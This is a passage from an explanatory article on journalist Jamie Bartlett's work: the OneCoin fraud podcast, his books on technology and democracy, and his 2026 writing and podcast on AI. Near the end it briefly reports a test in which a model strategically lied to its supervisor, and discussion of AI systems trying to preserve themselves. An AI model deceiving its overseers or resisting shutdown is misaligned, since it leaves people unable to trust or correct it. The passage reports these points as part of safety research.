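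The search for Ignatova produced much weaker evidence. FBI records showed that she flew from Sofia to Athens on 25 October 2017. For her later movements, Bartlett and Catt relied on memory, rumour, old photographs and anonymous tips. Several waiters in an Athens restaurant said she had eaten there in 2019, but private investigators had shown them photographs of Ignatova, which makes a mistaken identification more likely than if they had chosen from several faces. Someone else claimed that she had been in the same room as the reporters at a OneCoin beauty pageant in Bucharest, with her face altered by surgery. Old addresses and a friend's holiday pictures led Bartlett and Catt to Frankfurt, where an unnamed source assured them that she spent much of her time. Bartlett wrote that they did not know whether they had come close to finding her.

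Bjercke told Bartlett, again second-hand, that Ignatova had tried to close OneCoin early on but that "dark forces" would not let her. US prosecutors claimed to have evidence linking her brother Konstantin to organised crime, though that does not show who was giving the orders.

Serial audio suited the victims better than it suited the search. Long episodes gave people time to explain decisions that look foolish in a summary, and each new episode could prompt someone else to come forward. But a weekly series also has to give listeners a reason to return, and a doubtful sighting does that as well as a reliable one. The description of the Bucharest episode in the BBC's *The Missing Cryptoqueen* ends with the question "Who else could be there?" After the 2019 finale, Bartlett acknowledged in 11:FS's *There's not closure on this yet* that the story had no ending. When a ninth episode appeared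 in 2020, Richardson wrote in Stylist's *The Missing Cryptoqueen is back with a new episode* that it "helps solve the mystery".

Seven more episodes followed. In 2022 leaked files from Dubai showed that Ignatova had kept millions there. A 2024 episode examined a report by Bulgarian journalists that she had been murdered, although people claimed to have seen her long after the supposed date of her death. Four episodes in January 2026 followed new leads to Cape Town and returned to McAdam, who doubted the murder story. By then, according to the BBC, the search consumed her. She had also persuaded hundreds of other victims to join a lawsuit for compensation.

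### What the courts established, and the case in 2026

Courts have confirmed the podcast's account of the fraud, mostly by convicting people around Ignatova. Konstantin, who took over OneCoin when his sister vanished, pleaded guilty to several fraud charges. On 5 November 2019, the day after the podcast's finale, he testified in New York at the trial of Mark Scott, a lawyer. Scott was found guilty later that month and eventually sentenced to ten years in prison for laundering about $400 million, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, announced in *Former Law Firm Partner Sentenced To 10 Years In Prison*. Karl Sebastian Greenwood, OneCoin's co-founder, pleaded guilty in 2022 and was sentenced to 20 years in prison in 2023. The judge noted that OneCoin had no blockchain and no real coin, according to Bloomberg Law's *'Cryptoqueen' Sidekick Gets 20 Years For $4 Billion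 Ponzi* (2023).

No court has tried Ignatova over OneCoin, and the company told the BBC that it met every definition of a cryptocurrency. The leaked documents put OneCoin's sales at €4 billion between August 2014 and March 2017, and the US Justice Department later gave a figure of more than $4 billion for the fraud. Several people told Bartlett that the total could be €15 billion, but neither the documents nor the prosecutors support that figure.

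Victims will recover very little of it. In April 2026 the Justice Department opened a compensation scheme with just over $40 million available, about one cent for every dollar invested. German prosecutors charged Ignatova in September 2025 to stop the time limit from expiring. Their indictment names some 17,500 victims with losses of €57 million, and they have recovered about €10.1 million from the sale of two London flats. Guernsey Press' *Guernsey helps in seizure of 'Cryptoqueen'-linked asset* (2026) reported the forfeiture of £8.59 million from Guernsey structures that held two properties in Kensington, which is almost certainly the same money in a different currency.

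The flats also cast doubt on the City of London Police's decision to close a two-year investigation in August 2019, when the force said it could not identify UK assets with which to compensate investors. Ignatova had hidden her ownership of the flats behind Guernsey trusts. Oliver Bullough, a writer on financial secrecy, had shown Bartlett and Catt how easily owners could hide behind British companies in much the same way.

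On 5 October 2026 Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Finanzbetrug* reported that Ignatova's whereabouts were still unknown. The German charges will lapse in the summer of 2031.

### The book and later programmes

Bartlett's book *The Missing Cryptoqueen* (2022) gave more space to OneCoin's companies, its payment channels and the many other people involved. Sansom, reviewing it for the *Spectator*, called making sense of all this an "unenviable task" and questioned Bartlett's description of Ignatova as a genius businesswoman. The description fits her choice of sales network, though the scheme itself was an old one. The *Irish Times* called the book "shocking and compulsive".

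In *Believe in Magic* (2023), a seven-part podcast for BBC Studios, Bartlett investigated the collapse of a charity founded by Megan Bhari and supported by celebrities. As with OneCoin, outsiders had started checking the story long before he did. This time he also investigated the doubters, because strangers who scrutinise a family online can expose a deception but also do harm.

He has since presented *The Gatekeepers*, a BBC series about the power of social media companies. In April 2026 the *Cryptoqueen* feed carried a ten-minute introduction to another series, *Everything Is Fake*, according to Play Podcasts.

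## Arguments about technology: The People Vs Tech and How to Talk to AI

Alongside his research and reporting, Bartlett wrote about technology for the *Telegraph* and the *Spectator*. In December 2014 the *Telegraph* published his column about Facebook with a headline describing personal data as "a small price for a free service". Less than three and a half years later, he argued that exchanging personal data for free services was helping to destroy democracy.

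His move from one position to the other was uneven. A year before the Facebook column, in the Spectator's *Little Brothers are watching you* (2013), he had called companies that collect and sell personal data a greater menace than the state. He still thought users got an "incredible service" in return, but that the deal was becoming "a bit one-sided" because few people knew what they were agreeing to. One British firm had put a claim to its customers' immortal souls in its terms and conditions, and 7,000 people accepted it in a day. Bartlett expected competition to help, because companies that were open about how they used data would attract customers.

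The article also included an estimate that each person gave away up to £5,000 worth of data a year. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Bartlett's own figures for Acxiom, one of the largest data brokers. Acxiom held information on about 500 million consumers and had annual sales of just over $1 billion, or roughly $2 per consumer.

In the introduction to *The People Vs Tech* (2018), Bartlett describes how his optimism about digital technology gradually turned to near panic. At Demos, he had written pamphlets about how it would revive a tired political system. He now called social media a "giant advertising panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one watchman could observe any inmate at any time. He counted himself among the inmates, because an app showed that he had picked up his phone 77 times a day over five working days and spent a total of 24 hours on it.

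### Democracy and digital technology

*The People Vs Tech* argues mainly that democracy and digital technology work by different rules. Representative democracy developed in nation states with industrial economies and clear hierarchies, and it works slowly and within borders. Digital services cross borders and can grow very fast, because each new user makes them more attractive to the next. Bartlett blames this mismatch more than malice. He found most of the technology pioneers he met sincere, which he thought made them potentially more dangerous. He limits the argument to established Western democracies and names six pillars that support them, each facing its own threat.

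| Pillar | Main threat |
|---|---|
| Active citizens | Data collection, online nudges and reliance on machines for judgement |
| A shared culture | Information overload and online tribalism |
| Free elections | Micro-targeting and covert influence campaigns |
| Stakeholder equality | Automation of middle-income work |
| A competitive economy and civic freedom | Technology monopolies |
| Trust in authority | The dark net and cryptocurrencies |

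In his opening sentence, Bartlett predicts that the contest will be settled in "the coming few years", but he soon allows that it could take "a generation or two". Eight years later, neither side has won, so the shorter forecast looks wrong, but the longer one could still prove right.

On shared culture, Bartlett argues that social media companies make money from ordinary human weaknesses, such as a taste for outrage. Newspapers have always done this too, but they are legally responsible for what they print, and readers generally know their politics. YouTube's recommendations, by contrast, look neutral while shaping what 1.5 billion people see. Kevin Seidler, reviewing the book for the London School of Economics (LSE), was not sure any of this was new. He wondered whether Bartlett underestimated people's ability to sort through information, and whether populism was instead a reaction to years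 of growing inequality. Bartlett's own 2011 survey of populist parties' Facebook followers found that economics did little to explain their support, which is some evidence against the inequality explanation.

The chapter on elections is easier to criticise. Bartlett, who had interviewed members of Donald Trump's data campaign for the BBC, pointed out that Hillary Clinton would have won in 2016 if 55,000 people in three states had voted differently, and argued that online targeting could have made the difference. Ball (2018), a journalist who reviewed the book for UnHerd, called this "perhaps a stretch". Traditional media, WikiLeaks and Trump's wider strategy also played a part, and Cambridge Analytica had done little for Ted Cruz, whom it had backed against Trump in the primaries. In such a close election, anything that moved 55,000 votes was decisive, so the narrow margin does not favour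 one explanation over another.

Ball had a similar complaint about Facebook's "I voted" button, which may have raised turnout by about 340,000. Bartlett argued that Facebook could swing an election by showing the button only to one party's supporters, though he accepted that this had never happened.

He also argued that if every voter sees a different message, the country no longer has a common debate, and voters who suspect manipulation may stop trusting elections. This argument does not depend on the 2016 result and is a better reason for concern, although exaggerated accounts of what targeting can do add to the same distrust.

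The most concrete of his twenty proposals addresses this problem by requiring political parties to publish every advert, data point and targeting technique they used in an election. In Culture Trip's interview *The People vs Tech*, Bartlett predicted "the world's longest Excel spreadsheet ever" and said journalists would have to make sense of it. Ball thought the rule would be easy to enact. It would expose parties that made contradictory promises to different voters, though it could not show whether an advert had changed anyone's vote.

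### Handing moral judgement to machines

Bartlett's most distinctive claim about AI is that it could lead to a "moral singularity", a point at which people hand moral and political judgement over to machines. The name plays on the "singularity", the point at which AI improves itself so quickly that people lose control of it. A moral singularity could happen with less powerful AI, as long as software does one task after another better than people and people prefer not to decide for themselves.

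In the book extract published by the *Idler*, Bartlett argues that people learn to make moral judgements by saying controversial things, getting some of them wrong and changing their minds. He thinks social media discourages this, because posts last forever and anyone may be watching. For every angry troll, he writes, hundreds of users read and say nothing.

He developed his argument about AI in an essay for the *New Statesman*, *How AI could kill off democracy* (2018). If a machine repeatedly diagnoses illness better than a doctor, it could be unethical to ignore its advice. A government would also find it hard to turn down software that cut crime and saved money. Each of these choices may be sensible, but together they leave people with fewer decisions and make human judgement look slow and irrational.

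The argument is weakest where it moves from medicine to politics. Doctors can usually find out later whether a patient had a tumour, but nobody can check in the same way whether a country should spend more on schools or on pensions, because the answer depends on what people value. Software may predict the effects of each policy very well, but that is no reason to let it choose between them. Bartlett knows that programmers decide what question an algorithm answers, and he fears that everyone else will forget it.

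Bartlett's evidence that people are already giving up their judgement is thin. Nearly five million people in Britain had used iSideWith, an app that asks for a user's views and suggests a party, but some may have used it to learn about the parties and then made up their own minds. Bartlett would need to know how many simply voted as the app suggested.

Bartlett has a stronger case on accountability. In May 2018 the British health secretary blamed "a computer algorithm failure" after 450,000 women missed invitations to breast cancer screening. Bartlett asked whether responsibility lay with the programmer, the person who commissioned the software or the people who supplied the data. He expected "It was the algorithm" to become politicians' favourite excuse.

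In predictive policing, police forces use arrest data to decide where to send officers, who then make more arrests in those places. Bartlett described this as a loop of growing inequality, but the inequality grows only if the software gives high-arrest districts more than their proportional share of officers. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, one has 60 officers and the other 40, and every officer makes the same number of arrests. Software that assigns officers in proportion to arrests will keep the split at 60 to 40 indefinitely, which preserves the original bias but does not worsen it. If the software instead moves ten more officers each year to the district with the most arrests, the split becomes 70 to 30, then 80 to 20.

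Bartlett thought the likely result was a "shell" democracy that still had elections and members of parliament, while a small technical elite and opaque software made the real decisions. He told the bookshop Unity Books in October 2018 that this was frightening "mostly because it's plausible". People would have good gadgets, convenience and stability, and would hardly notice the decline of "quiet and boring things" such as a strong local press.

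A society of this kind would be hard to recognise from the outside, so the forecast is difficult to test. In the essay, Bartlett supported it with a survey in which only 30 per cent of American millennials called living in a democracy essential, compared with 72 per cent of people born in the 1930s. Those percentages count only respondents who chose the highest score on a ten-point scale, so they make young people look much more hostile to democracy than they were.

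### Automation and middle-income work

Bartlett's other main claim about AI is that it will shrink the middle class. He thinks the jobs most at risk are "routine cognitive" ones, office work that follows set procedures, and many of these pay middling wages. Well-paid work that calls for new ideas is harder to automate, and so is some badly paid work, such as cleaning, where every room is different.

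Bartlett expects unions to weaken and more of a country's income to go to the owners of capital, because they do not have to share profits with machines. He fears that people in a more unequal society will trust one another less and start fewer businesses, while the rich live apart from everyone else.

The forecast could therefore come true even with full employment, if displaced office workers ended up in worse-paid jobs. Bartlett also raises the prospect of mass unemployment, which is a much stronger claim.

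Evidence from 2026 suggests that young people are finding it harder to start work, but it does not show mass unemployment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France (*Generative AI*, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment.

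Neither result settles whether the middle class is shrinking. That would require tracking people's incomes as well as their jobs. Generative AI has also blurred the distinction Bartlett relied on. It can write, program and analyse, so the well-paid work that looked safe in 2018 is now exposed too.

### Monopolies, the state and the citizen

Bartlett opposed breaking up the largest technology companies, though many people who shared his worries wanted to. He thought the companies could provide their benefits only if they stayed whole. A social network is more useful when more people belong to it, so splitting one would make it worse for users. He proposed that regulators rethink what counts as a monopoly by looking at a company's power, its data and its control of public space, then limit that power directly.

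Bartlett had a good example of why prices are a poor guide. When London threatened to revoke Uber's licence, the company alerted all its users in the city, and a petition supporting it became the fastest-growing in the country that year. He remarked that BP had never asked him to campaign on fuel duty. But his objection to break-ups does not apply to all of them, because regulators could separate Facebook from Instagram and WhatsApp, which it bought, without dividing any of the three networks.

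Seidler was disappointed that Bartlett did not look more closely at the capitalism that encourages companies to behave this way. Bartlett had already said that he did not want to write another "whinge about rapacious capitalists", since democracy had "seen off plenty of them". Seidler has the stronger argument, because Bartlett himself does not attribute the danger only to the technology. He says social media companies design their services to be addictive because they sell advertising, and one of his twenty ideas is to break that business model.

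The sixth pillar is trust in authority. A democratic state sometimes has to use force to carry out the public's decisions and protect basic rights, and Bartlett feared that encryption and cryptocurrencies would weaken faith in the state by making the law harder to enforce. He had met crypto-anarchists while researching *The Dark Net*, and in *The People Vs Tech* he rejected their politics as abandoning people's responsibilities to one another.

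Ball found this "a tough sell" from an author who also warned about the enormous power of digital surveillance, especially as police had shut down most of the major dark net drug markets. Both fears can be justified, because a government may watch millions of ordinary people and still miss a few skilled criminals. Bartlett ended the book by comparing democracy to a ship passing between a whirlpool and a sea monster, with too much control on one side and too much freedom on the other, but the comparison doesn't indicate which danger is more immediate.

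Bartlett proposes a tax on robots and regulators for algorithms, but many of his proposals rely on people changing their own habits, for instance by resisting distraction and leaving their echo chambers. Walker (2019), in *The Era of Manipulation*, a review for the *Journal of Democracy*, called these suggestions excellent but doubted how much of the burden ordinary people could carry. He preferred the proposals on algorithms, advertising and campaign data because they dealt with the problems at their source.

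Bartlett had explained his emphasis on individuals in the Culture Trip interview. He said that people are "builders, too", rather than passive recipients of technology, and had helped to create the monopolies by using them. He wanted companies to take more responsibility and governments to regulate more aggressively, but thought the responsibility lay with "citizens above all".

He went further in *Why deleting Facebook is not the answer* (2018), an article published around the time of the book. He proposed that people treat data like fair trade coffee and choose companies with ethical policies, even if their services were more expensive and less efficient. He wrote that regulators had a big role, but that "nothing is as powerful as consumer choice". He had hoped for much the same from the market in 2013, so his proposed solution had changed less than his view of the problem.

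This does not answer Walker. A shopper who buys fair trade coffee still gets coffee, but someone who joins a small, ethical social network may find no friends there. Bartlett explained this effect himself in the article. Because of it, a boycott works only if many people leave together, and those who leave first lose the most.

Reviewers nevertheless liked the book's clarity. Seidler recommended it to newcomers and specialists, and Ball thought its proposals made it more than a complaint. *The People Vs Tech* won the 2019 Transmission Prize and reached the longlist for that year's Orwell Prize for Political Writing.

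### How to Talk to AI

Bartlett (2026) published *How to Talk to AI (And How Not To)* on 9 April 2026, after about a year of writing, and it became a *Sunday Times* bestseller. The publisher presents it as a guide for the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots every day to plan holidays, manage money, get therapy or find love. Its premise is that talking to AI is a skill, and that most people have started using chatbots without understanding how they work. Some become more productive, while others fall into conspiracy theories, delusions and psychosis.

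Part of the danger comes from how developers make chatbots. A chatbot builds its reply piece by piece from words likely to follow the conversation so far. Developers also train it on people's ratings of its answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. A user who describes a conspiracy may therefore get a fluent, sympathetic reply that develops the idea, and mistake it for independent confirmation.

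Bartlett described a different problem in 2018. The moral singularity came about because machines gave better answers than people, which made it reasonable to rely on them. A chatbot can harm someone by giving a bad answer convincingly. Learning to question it helps with such errors, but does little to stop people from handing over decisions to a machine that is usually right. Walker's objection also applies, because people who are already losing touch with reality are the least able to protect themselves by questioning a chatbot.

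In his newsletter, *How to Survive the Internet*, Bartlett has linked chatbots to his earlier criticism of social media. In spring 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman with addictive products. Bartlett called the verdict social media's "tobacco moment" and asked whether AI would be next.

His public image has also shifted towards AI. When he spoke at the LSE in June 2026, the university introduced him in *How to talk to AI* (2026) as the founder, in 2010, of "the UK's first AI research unit". This appears to mean CASM, which did train classifiers to sort tweets. But CASM opened a year or two after 2010, and British universities had been researching AI since the 1960s.

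Bartlett turned to the larger risks of AI more recently. In his 2018 essay he wrote that no machine was remotely close to human-level intelligence and that most experts thought it was 50 to 100 years away. He considered a comfortable loss of freedom more likely than a runaway machine. By 2026 that timeline looked far too long. In May and June that year he presented The Observer's *Endgame*, a podcast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could outperform people at every mental task. At about the same time, he devoted an issue of his newsletter to whether people should worry about AI "killing us all".

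For the podcast, Bartlett spoke to the safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn about a model that had strategically lied to the person supervising it during a test. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, explained why AI systems may try to preserve themselves. The final episode, "The People vs AI", asked why companies kept racing towards AGI if the risks were so great. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, said the reason was profit. Seidler had found a similar point missing from *The People Vs Tech*.

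Bartlett also cited a self-described AI optimist who put the chance of some kind of catastrophe from AGI at only 10 per cent. "I find that rather alarming," he said, in a passage quoted in *Endgame*, a short review by Podcast Rex. The figure is one person's judgement, and "some kind of catastrophe" could mean anything from a financial crash to human extinction, but few people would board an aircraft with a one in ten chance of a serious accident.

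In *Endgame*, Bartlett and O'Hagan disclosed that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had supported the series. One solution they examined was independent safety testing of AI companies, proposed by Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute.
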